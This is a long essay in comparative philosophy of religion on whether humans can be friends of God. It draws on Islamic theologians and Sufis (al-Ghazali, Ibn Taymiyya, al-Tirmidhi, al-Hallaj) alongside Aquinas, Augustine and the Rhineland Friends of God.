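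The Jahmite version of the disparity problem is harder than Aristotle's. Aristotle's gods are far better than human beings but still on the same scale, whereas on the Jahmite argument God and human beings share no scale, so becoming a better person would not narrow the gap.

### Keeping the verses

In Qur'an 5:54, God promises to bring a people whom he loves and who love him, so Muslim theologians could not simply deny that God loves anyone. Specialists in kalam, Islamic dialectical theology, instead gave the verb "love" a special meaning. According to Chittick (2012), in *Friendship and Love in Islamic Spirituality*, they held that God loves us by giving us commandments and that we love him by obeying them. This reading has some support in 3:31, where God tells Muhammad to say that people who love God should follow Muhammad, and that God will then love them.

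Al-Zamakhshari belonged to the Mu'tazilites, a school of kalam known for its trust in reason. In his comment on Qur'an 5:54, he explains that people love God by obeying him and avoiding what would anger him, and that God loves people by rewarding them, honouring them and being pleased with them. Al-Qushayri, an eleventh-century mystic from the rival Ash'arite school, defines God's love as his will to give someone a particular favour. He distinguishes it from mercy, which is God's will to bless people, whereas love is God's will to bring a person near to him.

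The Ash'arite definition fits better with the belief that God doesn't change. If God's love were the reward itself, it would begin when the reward began, but God can will from all eternity to honour Abraham and carry this out during Abraham's lifetime. The Ash'arites already believed that God has an eternal will, so they didn't need to give him a new attribute. They could also explain why Abraham has the title and most people don't, because God wills for him a favour that he does not will for others.

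Human love for God was as difficult for these theologians as God's love for human beings. Al-Juwayni, the Ash'arite who taught al-Ghazali, held that love is a kind of will and that people can only will something that might come about. Since God exists eternally, nobody can will him or, strictly speaking, love him, though a believer can want to serve him or receive his blessings. The claim that love is a kind of will is weak because people also love what they already have. Aquinas allowed for this when he said that love takes the form of delight when the good is present.

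Chittick explains why these scholars said so little about love. Love belongs to the inner life, and jurists, the experts in Islamic law, cannot legislate for that, because no court could enforce a command to love God or one's neighbour. Kalam was closely allied with law, and its experts thought of God mainly as an all-powerful lawgiver. They thought it absurd that weak and ignorant creatures could love such a God, or that he could deal with them except by telling them what to do. This is a good explanation, although jurists do deal with some things that no court can see. For example, they require a person to intend to pray, but anyone can form that intention at will, which is not true of love.

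Chittick sympathizes with the Sufis, the Muslim mystics, and his picture of kalam is rather harsh. Elkaisy-Friemuth (2006), in *God and Humans in Islamic Thought*, describes a kinder God in the work of Abd al-Jabbar, a Mu'tazilite who died about 1024. Abd al-Jabbar taught that God made human beings so that they could earn rewards, and that God has a duty to help them do so. To make them think, God puts warnings in their minds and sometimes makes them suffer. He also gives them the first certain knowledge from which their reasoning starts, and a feeling of calm when they reach the truth. Such a God takes great trouble to help people, as a conscientious teacher might, but he need not be fond of them.

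The kalam theologians accepted that God and human beings are too unlike for friendship in the ordinary sense, so they did not solve the disparity problem. The relationship that remains is close to the loyal love that Moran found in Assyrian treaties. This view has the advantage of not understating the distance between God and human beings, and Abraham's title still sets him apart. But it leaves no way to distinguish a person who loves God from one who obeys him for the reward.

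### Al-Ghazali on why people love

Al-Ghazali answered the kalam theologians in book 36 of his *Revival of the Religious Sciences*, from which the story of Barkh also comes. He was an Ash'arite and an expert in law, so he knew their position from the inside. In Fazl-ul-Karim's English version, *Revival of Religious Learnings*, he reports that some learned men think love for God is impossible, because love grows only towards "a being of equal status", and that they take love for God to mean worship. In *The Alchemy of Happiness*, his shorter Persian treatment, the objection is that nobody can love a being of another species. The first wording resembles Aristotle's objection about rank, and the second resembles the Jahmite objection about kind.

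Al-Ghazali's first reply is that Muslims all agree that loving God is a duty, and nobody can have a duty to do something that doesn't exist. He adds that love cannot mean obedience, because obedience results from love. This won't persuade an opponent who thinks the duty to love is just the duty to obey. The texts al-Ghazali quotes are stronger evidence than this argument. In Qur'an 9:24, God asks whether people's parents, children, businesses and houses are dearer to them than he is. People don't obey their houses, so the comparison makes sense only if they can hold God dear in something like the way they hold their houses dear. In a hadith, a desert Arab asks Muhammad when the Resurrection will come, and Muhammad asks how he has prepared for it. The man says that he has not done much praying or fasting, but that he loves God and his Prophet. Muhammad tells him that a person will be with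 the one he loves.

Al-Ghazali also tells a story in which the angel of death comes for Abraham, who asks whether anyone has ever seen a friend take a friend's life. God asks in reply whether anyone has ever seen a friend unwilling to meet his friend, and Abraham tells the angel to go ahead. The exchange would lose its point if *khalil* meant only someone whom God rewards.

Al-Ghazali defines love as an inclination towards something that gives pleasure. This seems to tie love to the senses, but he points out that people love things they can't see or touch. Muhammad said that he loved perfume, women and prayer, and prayer does not please any of the five senses. People love the early caliphs for their character, although they died long ago. The heart is a kind of sixth sense, which perceives inner beauty as the eye perceives outer beauty. Al-Ghazali then gives five causes of love and argues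 that each leads to God:

- *One's own existence.* Everyone wants to go on living and to become more perfect. God gives people their existence at every moment, as a tree gives shade, and someone who loves the shade on a hot day should love the tree.
- *Benefits received.* People love whoever helps them, and every benefit ultimately comes from God. He made the donor and his wealth, and he put the idea of giving into the donor's mind. A donor is like a king's treasurer, who deserves no thanks for paying out what the king tells him to. He also gets something in exchange, such as praise or a reward in the next world. Only God gives without wanting anything.
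- *Goodness to others.* People love a just and generous king in a distant country although they will never get anything from him. God is good to everyone.
- *Beauty.* People love prophets and great scholars for their knowledge, power and freedom from faults. God has all of these without limit.
- *Hidden affinity.* Sometimes two people love each other for no reason that anyone can see, because their souls are alike. Al-Ghazali believes that something similar is true of human beings and God.

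The first two causes give people a reason to be grateful to God, but the love they produce looks self-interested. Al-Ghazali says that a patient loves health for its own sake and his doctor only because the doctor brings it. By the same reasoning, people who love God for keeping them alive love life for its own sake and God only because he sustains it. The example of the shade has the same difficulty, since most people stop caring about the tree when the weather turns cool.

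The third and fourth causes avoid this. In *The Alchemy of Happiness*, al-Ghazali calls the love inspired by great and good men of the past more disinterested, and he quotes God as asking whether he would not deserve worship even if he had made neither heaven nor hell. But neither cause produces friendship, because someone who admires a dead scholar or a distant king does not expect to be loved back. Aristotle would call this one-sided love goodwill.

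The argument about benefits also creates a problem for human friendship. If a neighbour who feeds me is only God's treasurer, I owe the neighbour nothing. Al-Ghazali accepts something close to this, since he says people should love others only for God's sake. Adams's schoolgirl, who loved her mother with part of her heart, would have found this no easier to accept than the priest's advice. Aquinas at least had an account of how loving people because of God could also be loving them for themselves. Al-Ghazali comes nearest to one when he says the beauty we love in others reflects God's.

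### The affinity

The fifth cause is the one that answers the Jahmites, who said that no affinity exists between God and human beings. Al-Ghazali cites Muhammad's saying that God created man in his own likeness, and concludes that people can love God "however great the distance between them".

In the *Revival*, al-Ghazali divides the affinity between God and human beings into a part that he can write about and a part that he cannot. The first is taking on God's qualities, such as knowledge, mercy and generosity, as far as a human being can. Sufis and philosophers both emphasised this idea. Chittick says that the philosophers called it *ta'alluh*, which he translates as "deiformity", and that they counted friendship among the highest virtues of a soul that had reached it.

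Al-Ghazali gives only hints about the second part. He mentions that God breathed his spirit into Adam and made him his deputy on earth. He also tells how God asked Moses why he had not visited him when he was sick. Moses did not see how the lord of heaven and earth could be sick, and God explained that one of his servants had been ill and that Moses would have found God with him. Al-Ghazali stops there because he thinks the subject is beyond most people. Some readers of such sayings imagined that God has a body, and others concluded that God enters human beings or unites with them. In the *Revival*, al-Ghazali gives the Christian belief about Jesus as an example of the second mistake. Ibn Arabi, a century later, wrote far more freely about these matters.

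Al-Ghazali frustratingly stops here, although his argument depends mostly on this affinity. The part he explains is still enough to answer the Jahmites, who needed to show that there is no affinity of any kind, because a just man has some affinity with a just God. It is less clear whether this is enough for friendship, since two people may both be generous without having met. Aquinas would have added that God shares something with his friends, as citizens share a city. Al-Ghazali also has a shared activity in mind, but he describes it more as seeing than as living together. He thinks the knowledge of God that people gain on earth will become the sight of him in the next world, as a date stone becomes a palm tree.

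Al-Ghazali is careful to describe the affinity as likeness, not equality. He compares a person approaching God to a student who approaches his teacher's level of knowledge by learning, while the teacher stays where he is. But a student may catch up with his teacher or even overtake him, whereas nobody can catch up with God, because God's perfection has no limit.

### God loves only himself

After explaining how people can love God, al-Ghazali turns to God's love for people, where he goes most of the way back to the kalam theologians' position. He defined love as an inclination towards something pleasant, and he thinks that only an incomplete being can be inclined towards what it lacks. Since God has always had every perfection, "love" cannot mean the same thing when people use it of God and of themselves. He thinks this is true even of "existence", because everything other than God borrows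 its existence from him.

Al-Ghazali quotes Abu Sa'id, a Persian Sufi of the generation before him. When Abu Sa'id heard someone recite that God loves people and they love him, he said that God does love them, because he loves only himself. Al-Ghazali explains that nothing exists except God and what God has made. An author who loves his own books in a sense loves nothing outside himself, and God likewise loves people because they are his work.

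Chittick gives a warmer account of the same idea, which many Sufis shared. God is beautiful and loves beauty, according to a hadith that al-Ghazali also uses. In loving his own beauty he loves every beauty that could come from it, and he created human beings to reflect more of it than anything else does. He is infinitely rich and gains nothing by loving them, so his love is a gift without conditions. Chittick distinguishes this creative love, which goes to everyone, from a responsive love, which God gives to people whose conduct has become beautiful. Responsive love is nearer to friendship because people can gain or lose it by what they do, though most of the writers Chittick describes add that God's grace also produces the effort that wins it.

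Al-Ghazali writes that when God loves a particular person, he draws that person near by clearing away worldly distractions and lifting the veil from the person's heart. To illustrate this, al-Ghazali compares two kings. One keeps a slave close because he enjoys the slave's company, wants his advice or needs someone to prepare his meals. The other wants nothing from his slave and lets him come and go freely only because the slave's fine character makes him fit to be there. People would say that both kings love their slaves, but God's love is like the second king's.

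The second king has none of the ulterior motives that troubled the kabbalists' account of God's need. But he also gets no pleasure from the slave's company. He recognises that the slave deserves to be admitted, as a fair-minded examiner could. Al-Ghazali traces God's love to God's eternal will to bring the person near, so his definition of God's side of the friendship is close to al-Qushayri's.

The love is therefore mutual only in a limited sense. The human being longs for God and delights in him, but al-Ghazali denies that God can do either. Aristotle's requirement that friends wish each other good for the other's own sake is also hard to apply, since God wishes people good as his own work, much as a gardener may do everything possible for a rose but want it to flourish because it is hers.

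Al-Ghazali's stories suggest more than this. God tells Moses that Barkh makes him laugh three times a day, and it is hard to see how the second king could say this of his slave. Al-Ghazali could answer that God's laughter is a figure of speech for his favour, and an Ash'arite would have to. Readers who remember the story of Barkh but not the comparison with the kings will imagine a friendlier God than al-Ghazali's theory allows.

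### Love in a manner fitting to God

Ibn Taymiyya and his student Ibn al-Qayyim thought that none of this was necessary. They belonged to the Hanbalite school of law, which followed Ibn Hanbal and distrusted kalam. According to Ascione's *Parables of the Lovers* (2025), Joseph Bell wrote the first comprehensive English study of love in Islam (1979) partly to correct the idea that this school had no sympathy for mysticism. Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn al-Qayyim, two of the four authors Bell studied, both wrote at length about loving God.

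Ibn Taymiyya's rule was to affirm whatever the Qur'an and the hadiths ascribe to God, without asking how it is so and without likening God to creatures. By this rule, God really loves, in a manner fitting to him. Ibn Abi al-Izz, a fourteenth-century judge who followed Ibn Taymiyya's theology, defends the rule in his *Commentary on the Creed of At-Tahawi*. He complains that the Qur'an describes in detail what God is like and only briefly what he is not, while the kalam theologians do the reverse.

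Ibn Taymiyya's best argument is that the Ash'arites treat will and love differently for no good reason. They say that God cannot literally love, because love is a creature's inclination towards what suits it, so they interpret his love as will. But a creature's will is also an inclination, towards gaining some benefit or avoiding some harm. If the Ash'arites reply that this describes only human will, and that God has a will that fits him, then he may equally have a love that fits him.

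An Ash'arite could reply that reason proves God's will, because the world might have been different and someone must have chosen how it would be, whereas no such argument proves his love. Ibn Taymiyya answered that the honour God gives the obedient is evidence of his love in the same way. He added that a lack of rational proof would not disprove God's love, which scripture affirms. The Ash'arites have no good reply to this comparison between will and love, though it would not trouble someone like Jahm, who denied that God has any attributes.

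Ibn Taymiyya also distinguished three meanings of the word *munasaba*. It can mean kinship, but God has no relatives. It can mean that two things are equals or of the same sort, but nothing is God's equal. It can also mean agreement in some respect, and in this sense God and his friends do have an affinity, because they love what he loves and do what he commands. For example, God is just and loves people who act justly. The Jahmites had used the first two meanings to rule out the third. Ibn Taymiyya's answer is clearer than al-Ghazali's because it doesn't rely on secrets. It also comes close to Aquinas's idea that friends of God want what he wants. Neither man thought that such agreement requires equality, though Aquinas, unlike Ibn Taymiyya, also looked for some equality.

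Ibn Taymiyya also saw God's love as more responsive than al-Ghazali did. He thought that God acts and speaks when he wills, one thing after another, and can become pleased with someone he was not pleased with before. So when Abraham did well, God's pleasure in him was a response. Kalam theologians regarded this view as disastrous because their proof that the world had a beginning relied on the premise that whatever passes through changing states must itself have begun. If God passes through changing states, the same proof shows that God had a beginning too. Ibn Taymiyya rejected the proof, but anyone who finds it convincing would have to give up one of the main arguments for God's existence to accept a responsive God.

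Ibn al-Qayyim applied this approach to God's joy. In a well-known hadith, a man crossing a desert loses the camel carrying his food and water, and lies down to die. He wakes to find it beside him. Muhammad says that God is happier when one of his servants repents than this man is to see his camel. Ibn al-Qayyim insisted that the joy is real, but described it as the joy of a generous giver, not of someone who needed what he received. Crescas reached almost the same view by philosophical argument. Ibn al-Qayyim started from the hadith, which let him accept that God feels joy because a person has repented, an idea that Crescas's account would not easily allow.

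The hadith goes a little further than Ibn al-Qayyim does, since the traveller is happy precisely because he would have died without the camel. Once Ibn al-Qayyim removes the need, it is hard to say what the joy is like, and "in a manner fitting to him" doesn't help, because it only rules out ways of imagining it. The phrase protects God's love from every objection but leaves people with little idea of what they are receiving. A believer may not mind this, since children can be sure that their parents love them long before they understand what their parents feel.

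### The highest degree of love

On this account, *khulla*, the bond between God and his *khalil*, is literally the most complete form of love. Ibn al-Qayyim lists ten degrees of love, which begin with attachment and rise through longing, passion and worship to *khulla*. He connects *khulla* with a verb for passing into the gaps of something, so a *khalil* is someone whose love has filled every part of his heart.

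Ibn Taymiyya thought that perfect love for God goes together with perfect servitude. Jesus contrasts friends with servants, but Ibn Taymiyya holds that nobody is more completely God's servant than his *khalil*. He notes that the Qur'an calls Muhammad God's servant in the verse about his miraculous night journey, when God honoured him most. This is one answer to the disparity problem, since a love that consists partly in submission doesn't need equality, and equality would weaken it. But this friendship is far from the kind Aristotle thought best. Although God really loves the *khalil*, Aristotle would still have called their relationship friendship by superiority.

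Ibn al-Qayyim used the idea that love fills the heart to explain why God told Abraham to sacrifice his son, whom he identified as Ishmael. Abraham had asked God for a child, and when the child came, love for him took up part of Abraham's heart. God was jealous of that part and ordered Abraham to kill the boy. Once Abraham was ready to do it, his heart belonged to God alone, and the boy no longer needed to die. This gives the order a purpose that concerns the friendship itself, which the other explanations of Moriah lack. But it makes God's love resemble a jealous man's, and only the human friend has to be exclusive. Muhammad could not take Abu Bakr as his *khalil* because he already had God, but God, who had Abraham, also took Muhammad.

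## Who counts as a friend of God?

Ibn Kathir and other Sunni commentators reserve the title *khalil* for Abraham and Muhammad, but the Qur'an uses another word, *awliya*, for a much larger group of God's friends. In 10:62 God promises that his *awliya* will have nothing to fear and will not grieve, and in the next verse he describes them as those who believe and are mindful of him. Yet Muslims also came to use the word for a small number of holy men and women, and according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Awlīāʾ*, Europeans commonly translate it as "saints".

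### Protector and protégé

The singular of *awliya* is *wali*. In 2:257 God is the *wali* of the believers and leads them out of darkness into light, so they are his *awliya*. Landolt (1987) explains in *Walāyah* that the Qur'an uses the same word for both partners in a close bond, such as kinsmen or allies, who may have to defend each other and may inherit from each other.

The partners could be unequal. The word *mawla*, which is related to *wali*, could mean either a former owner or the slave he had freed. In Islamic law a *wali* is the guardian who gives a bride in marriage or acts for someone who cannot manage his own affairs. Vincent Cornell, in *Morocco and the Problem of Sainthood in Islamic Studies*, thinks that *wali* in the Qur'an more often means a guardian or protector than a friend, and that the sense of closeness to God is prominent only in the plural, as in 10:62.

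The word therefore covers friendship between a superior and an inferior, so the disparity problem hardly arises. A guardian, for example, can be older and richer than the orphan in his care. But this does not fully answer Aristotle, because the friendship he said was impossible with a god is not a bond like that of patron and client.

The Ash'arite mystic al-Qushayri gave the word *wali* a passive and an active sense, and held that a true *wali* must be both. In the passive sense, a *wali* is someone whose affairs God takes over completely, without leaving him to himself for a moment. In the active sense, he is someone who takes it on himself to worship and obey God without interruption by sin. With only the first, he would be like a child whose guardian does everything for him, and with only the second, he would be a hard-working servant. Al-Qushayri's *wali* contributes to the relationship,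 as Aristotle expected of the lesser friend. But few people can obey God without interruption, so this definition fits far fewer people than the Qur'an's description of the *awliya* does.

The Arabic noun for friendship with God, *walaya*, closely resembles *wilaya*, which usually means authority. Arabic writers normally leave out short vowels, so the two words look the same in writing. At the shrine of the poet Rumi in Konya, a calligraphic panel forms a face from two of God's names, *Wali* (the friend) and *Wāli* (the governor), which differ by one letter. In *Seeking God's Face*, Morris interprets the panel as showing how God's friendship and his rule belong together.

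Medieval grammarians disagreed about how to tell the two nouns apart. Nizam al-Din Awliya, a Sufi master in fourteenth-century India, used them in the opposite way from most modern scholars. He used one for the special love between a master and God, which the master takes with him when he dies, and the other for what passes between the master and his disciples, which he can leave to a successor. So on his account a disciple can inherit a master's authority but not his friendship with God.

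### From duty to love

Muslims who want to know how a person becomes a *wali* usually turn to a hadith in which Muhammad reports God's words. In it, God declares war on anyone who shows enmity to his *wali*, which Amrayn's *40 Hadith Nawawi 38* translates as "friend" and *Sahih al-Bukhari 6502* as "pious worshipper". The duties God has laid on his servant, such as the daily prayers, are the means of drawing near that God loves most. The servant keeps drawing nearer through voluntary devotions until God loves him. God then becomes the hearing with which he hears, the sight with which he sees, the hand with which he strikes and the foot with which he walks. If he asks for something, God gives it, and if he asks for protection, God protects him.

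In *Drawing Closer to Allah*, a talk on this hadith, the British Muslim scholar Abdal Hakim Murad says that God at first loves the duties, and so loves a person only in so far as that person is performing them, but later comes to love the person. Murad thinks it is wrong to say that God loves everybody, because God cannot love imperfection.

The extra devotions help distinguish someone who loves God from someone who obeys him for the reward, a problem the kalam theologians left open. A person who says only the required prayers may be avoiding punishment. Someone who chooses to get up at night to pray is more likely to be doing it out of love, though he could still be hoping for a larger reward.

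Aquinas held that God's gift of charity comes before a friend's good deeds, whereas in the hadith the deeds come first and God loves the servant in response. This makes the friendship more like one between human beings, who also have to win each other's affection. But it also means that the servant must earn God's love and can hardly count on it while he is still drawing near.

Ibn Hajar al-Asqalani, a fifteenth-century scholar, collected readings of the words about hearing and sight to rule out their apparent meaning, that God enters the person's body. Murad reports two of them. In one, the friend looks only at what God commands him to look at and goes only where God commands. In the other, he uses his senses and limbs only in obedience to God. Both make friendship an agreement of wills, as Ibn Taymiyya and Aquinas did. Mystics who believed in union with God read the words more boldly.

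In al-Bukhari's version, God adds that he hesitates over nothing as much as over taking the believer's soul, because the believer hates death and God hates to disappoint him. The version in the popular collection of forty hadiths by al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century scholar, leaves this out. The passage is the warmest part of the hadith and the hardest for a theologian to accept, since a God who knows everything has no reason to hesitate. Some scholars have also criticised the hadith's chain of transmitters, according to *Hadith #38*, although most Sunnis accept it because it is in al-Bukhari's collection.

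Anyone can say extra prayers, so the hadith seems to open God's friendship to every Muslim, but it does not identify those who have attained it. In another saying, which Encyclopaedia Iranica quotes, God says that his friends are under his domes and that only he knows them. If that is true, people can be sure of avoiding a war with God only by harming nobody.

### Al-Tirmidhi's forty

Al-Hakim al-Tirmidhi, who lived in the ninth century near what is now the border between Uzbekistan and Afghanistan, was the first writer to work out a full theory of *walaya*. He accepted that all believers share a general *walaya*, but he was more interested in the special kind that belongs to a few.

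According to Radtke's *A Forerunner of Ibn al-'Arabî*, al-Tirmidhi distinguished two kinds of friend. The first is God's friend because he gives God what he owes him. He keeps his religious duties down to the smallest detail and then tries to turn his bad qualities into good ones. Al-Tirmidhi thought that the heart contains a light by which a person knows God, but that the lower self, which lives in the belly, sends up smoke that hides it. Trying to train the self strengthens it, because the self is doing the training. This friend can reach God's throne but cannot go in unless God lifts him over the last step. Al-Tirmidhi ranked the second kind higher. God has kept this friend's self clean from birth and draws him in all at once, so he never has this struggle.

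Al-Tirmidhi also knew the problem from experience. Independent Philosophy's *Al-Hakim al-Tirmidhi* reports that his attempts to humble himself had little effect until other scholars accused him of heresy and of claiming to be a prophet. The ruler at Balkh had him reprimanded, and this unplanned humiliation humbled him more than his own exercises had.

Al-Tirmidhi and Aquinas agreed that effort alone cannot make anyone God's friend. But Aquinas concluded that God raises all his friends by grace, while al-Tirmidhi gave a few of them a position that nobody else could reach by trying. He believed that forty such friends became Muhammad's true successors after his death, in place of the caliphs and his family. In al-Tirmidhi's view, God speaks to people through them, they ensure that people apply God's law properly, and the world could not continue without them.

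Sufis later described hierarchies of this sort. In one tradition that Landolt reports, the life and death of all nations depend on 356 friends of God. Three hundred have hearts like Adam's, forty like Moses's, seven like Abraham's, five like the angel Gabriel's, three like Michael's, and one like that of Seraphiel, the angel who will announce the resurrection. When one of them dies, God promotes someone from the rank below, and he fills gaps in the lowest rank with ordinary people.

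### The friends of the Imams

Shi'i Muslims already believed that the survival of true religion depends on a few people close to God. They hold that authority passed from Muhammad to his cousin Ali, and then to a line of Ali's descendants, the Imams. After his last pilgrimage, Muhammad is said to have told a gathering, "He whose *mawla* I am, Ali is his *mawla*." Sunnis generally take *mawla* here to mean a friend whom Muslims should love, while Shi'is take it to mean a master whom they must obey. Landolt finds the earliest sure evidence for the Shi'i reading in the work of a poet who died in 743, more than a century after the event.

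In the classical Shi'i collections, *walaya* means devotion to the Imams. It is the chief pillar of Islam there, as belief in one God is for Sunnis, and no prayer or fast counts without it. The Imam Ja'far al-Sadiq said the night before each Friday is joyful for God's *awliya* (friends), because Muhammad and the Imams then reach God's throne, and al-Sadiq himself returns with new knowledge. Masterton, in *A Comparative Exploration of the Spiritual Authority of the Awliya'*, cites this to support the Shi'i view that only the Imams are God's friends. Other Shi'i traditions use *awliya* for people who love the Imams, and in one of them helping such a person is as good as helping the Imams themselves.

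In Shi'i theology, ordinary believers are friends of God's friends, the Imams, and reach God through them. Aquinas also describes charity as spreading to a friend's friends, but for him it starts with God and then reaches other people.

Masterton argues that the Sufis took much of their teaching from the Imams without saying so. Ja'far used the same word for spiritual stations as al-Tirmidhi, about a century earlier, and the earliest Shi'i hierarchies of hidden friends are also older than al-Tirmidhi's. Encyclopaedia Iranica mentions, as evidence against borrowing, that al-Tirmidhi refers only to the Qur'an and his own mystical experience, and that he wrote a harsh attack on the Shi'is. This doesn't rule out borrowing, since people do learn from opponents they have read closely enough to attack, but nobody has produced a passage that he demonstrably copied.

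The Shi'i commentator Tabataba'i held that anyone may reach *walaya*, or closeness to God, and so keep company with the Imams, but that nobody else can share their *wilaya*, the authority God gave them. On this view, other holy people gain no right to be obeyed, however close they come to God.

### Does a friend outrank a prophet?

By the late ninth century, some Sufis were placing God's friends above the prophets, probably because a prophet carries messages to other people while a friend seems to be occupied with God alone. In chapter 18 of the Qur'an, Moses follows an unnamed servant of God who understands things Moses does not, and many Muslims have considered this man a friend of God (*wali*).

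Al-Kharraz, a Sufi from Baghdad, wrote a short book against the idea that God's friends rank above prophets. He argued that prophets are God's friends before they become prophets, so prophecy adds something to friendship and cannot rank below it. Al-Tirmidhi also placed the friends below the prophets, but he still faced accusations of ranking them higher. Other Sufis distinguished the two groups by their wording. They called prophets sinless but described friends as protected by God from sin, and they called the wonders of prophets "miracles" and those of friends "marvels."

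Ibn Arabi, the thirteenth-century mystic from Spain, accepted that a prophet is superior to a friend of God, but added that a prophet is both, and that his friendship is superior to his prophethood. He pointed out that God calls himself *wali* and never calls himself a prophet. Prophecy ended with Muhammad, but friendship with God does not end.

This still left the question of who was the last and greatest of the friends. Muhammad is the Seal of the Prophets, and al-Tirmidhi had written of a matching Seal of the Friends. *Sayyid Haydar Amuli's Seal of Absolute Walaya* (2021) says that al-Tirmidhi left later generations to work out who this was, although Masterton reports that Radtke and a colleague think he meant himself. Ibn Arabi named two Seals, Jesus for friendship in general and himself for the kind that comes from Muhammad, and insisted that both must obey Muhammad's law. Amuli, a fourteenth-century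 Shi'i who admired him, gave the two places to Ali and the twelfth Imam. In these rival lists, writers tend to find the greatest friend of God in their own tradition, and sometimes in themselves.

### Friends of the emperor

Christians inherited a similar uncertainty. The Wisdom of Solomon, a Jewish book in Greek that Catholics and Orthodox Christians include in the Bible, says that God's wisdom enters holy souls and makes them "friends of God, and prophets" (7:27). Friendship is again next to prophecy, but here it is open to every generation. Early Christians often called martyrs friends of God. The historian Peter Brown, in *The Cult of the Saints* (1981), argues that people turned to the martyrs for help because they were close to God, much as Romans turned to a powerful patron. Cornell describes the *wali* in nearly the same terms, as a king's friend who is the king's protégé and so becomes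 a patron to everyone who wants something from the king.

Augustine tells a story in his *Confessions* (VIII.6) that makes the comparison with a king in order to reject it. He heard it in Milan from Ponticianus, a Christian with a post at court. While the emperor was watching the games at Trier, Ponticianus and three other officials went for a walk and split into pairs. Two of them found a life of Antony, the Egyptian hermit, in a cottage where some monks lived. One began to read, and asked his companion what they hoped to gain from all their work. He said the most they could expect was to become friends of the emperor, which would take years and be dangerous, whereas he could become a friend of God at once if he wished. Both men left the emperor's service and stayed at the cottage. Their fiancées then dedicated themselves to God as well.

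An emperor's friendship is scarce because courtiers compete for it and he can take it away. In Augustine's *Confessions*, an imperial official believes he can become God's friend just by wishing to, though he gives up his career and his planned marriage to do so. Ponticianus and another companion weep for themselves and go back to the palace. Ponticianus is a baptised Christian who prays often, but Augustine does not say whether he too is a friend of God. The wish itself can also be difficult, as Augustine shows a few chapters later when he orders himself to want the same life and cannot.

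### The Friends of God in the Rhineland

In the fourteenth century, a loose network of priests, nuns and lay people along the Rhine called themselves the Friends of God. They lived through the Black Death and a quarrel between pope and emperor in which the pope suspended public worship in towns that supported the emperor. One of their leading preachers was Johannes Tauler, a Dominican influenced by Meister Eckhart, who taught that the soul can become one with God. Tauler said that Christendom would not last an hour without the friends of God. Al-Tirmidhi made a very similar claim about his forty friends of God.

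Rulman Merswin, a Strasbourg banker who gave up his business in 1347, took the idea further. In his *Book of the Nine Rocks*, people climb a mountain in nine stages, and only a handful reach the top. Merswin also circulated writings attributed to a layman called "the Friend of God from the Oberland". In the best known of them, the layman tells a famous preacher that he is still a Pharisee and orders him to stop preaching for two years, and the preacher obeys. Scholars since the nineteenth century have mostly concluded that Merswin or somebody close to him invented the layman.

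Outside fiction, such obedience could be dangerous. In 1393 the authorities in Cologne burned a monk, Martin of Mainz, for submitting to a layman, Nicholas of Basel. The inquisitors accused him of believing that he could kill without sin if Nicholas told him to. The charges come from his enemies and may be exaggerated, but they show what the Church feared from people who claimed to be close to God without holding church office.

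Sufi masters had a more settled authority, since they led orders and disciples swore allegiance to them. Al-Hujwiri, an eleventh-century Sufi, called God's friends the governors of the universe. Muslims had ways of testing whether someone was a friend of God. In a story Murad retells, Abu Yazid al-Bistami, a famous *wali*, went to a mosque to see a man reputed to be one, heard him clear his throat disgustingly and left without speaking to him. He said that someone who could not keep the small courtesies of God's law was unlikely to be keeping God's secrets.

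A test of manners will not catch someone who behaves well in public but misbehaves in private. In *Friendships, Fidelities and Sufi Imaginaries*, Sa'diyya Shaikh notes recent cases in which male teachers used their position to arrange secret marriages with female students. She cites Qur'an 9:71, which calls believing men and women *awliya* of one another, and looks for a form of *walaya* without the old hierarchy. The verse concerns friendship between believers, so it does not show that all of them are equally near to God, but it does show that *awliya* need not imply that one person has authority over another.

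### A friendship for everyone

Aquinas held that everyone who has charity is God's friend, whether monk or official, and that this friendship gives no one authority over anyone else. Some people have more charity than others, but even a person with very little is God's friend.

If baptism is enough to make someone a friend of God, the word "friend" may come to mean very little. Aquinas held that baptism gives charity even to infants, so a baby a few days old can be a friend of God, though it does very little as a friend. Aquinas would answer that the baby has the disposition to love God and will use it later, as a sleeping man still has his virtues, but two people who have not yet done anything together are only potential friends. The number of God's friends is not a problem. Aristotle thought that people with a great many friends are not really anyone's friend, because nobody can share his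 life with a crowd, but the God Aquinas describes has unlimited time and attention.

Adults have a different difficulty, because they usually cannot be sure that they are God's friends. Aquinas taught that nobody can be certain of having charity unless God reveals it, and that people can otherwise go only by signs, such as delight in God and a clear conscience. Murad says much the same of the *wali*, who generally does not know that he is one. Ibrahim ibn Adham, an eighth-century ascetic, was frightened whenever something wonderful happened to him, in case God was tricking him. This uncertainty keeps people humble and makes it harder for them to use their friendship with God to control others. But it also makes the relationship harder to call a friendship in Aristotle's sense, which requires both sides to know of each other's goodwill.

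## If the friend is united with God, are there still two friends?

Some mystics felt no uncertainty about being God's friends, because they believed they had become one with him. They answered the disparity problem by saying that love removes the inequality. Greeks had described human friends in similar terms. Aristotle quotes a proverb that friends are "one soul", and an ancient biographer reports that he called a friend one soul in two bodies. In Plato's *Symposium*, the comic playwright Aristophanes imagines lovers who long to grow together into one, but Aristotle remarks in the *Politics* that if they did, one or both would perish.

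Friendship needs two friends, so a mystic who overcomes his inequality with God through union may also end the friendship. But mystics meant different things by union. Whether a friendship remains depends on whether the human being keeps a will of his own, and on who does the loving.

### "I am the Truth"

Al-Hallaj, a preacher from southern Iran, told crowds to look for God inside their own souls. The authorities in Baghdad imprisoned him for about nine years and executed him in 922. Muslims remember him above all for saying *ana'l-haqq*, "I am the Truth". Because *haqq* is also a name for God, later readers generally took him to mean "I am God".

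Nobody knows exactly when al-Hallaj said "Ana'l-Haqq" ("I am the Truth"), or whether he died for it. In Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Ḥallāj, Abu'l-Moḡiṯ Ḥosayn*, Jawid Mojaddedi writes that the earliest account sets the saying in the circle of al-Shibli, a Baghdad Sufi. In versions from some decades later, al-Hallaj says it privately to al-Junayd, the most respected Sufi teacher in the city. According to a popular report, the court condemned him on a different pretext, a passage advising people who could not travel to Mecca to build a copy of the Kaaba and make their pilgrimage there. Mojaddedi also says that no reliable manuscript of al-Hallaj's writings contains the phrase. Annemarie Schimmel disagrees in Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Ana'l-Ḥaqq*. She places it in his *Kitab al-Tawasin*, where he discusses Satan's boast of being better than Adam and Pharaoh's claim to be the highest lord. A passage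 from that book in *al-Hallāj, Abu ʾl–Mughīth al-ḥusain b. Mansur*, an encyclopaedia entry, makes the claim more modest. Al-Hallaj tells people who do not recognise God to recognise his signs at least, and adds, "I am that sign". If he is a sign of God, he is distinct from God and could be his friend.

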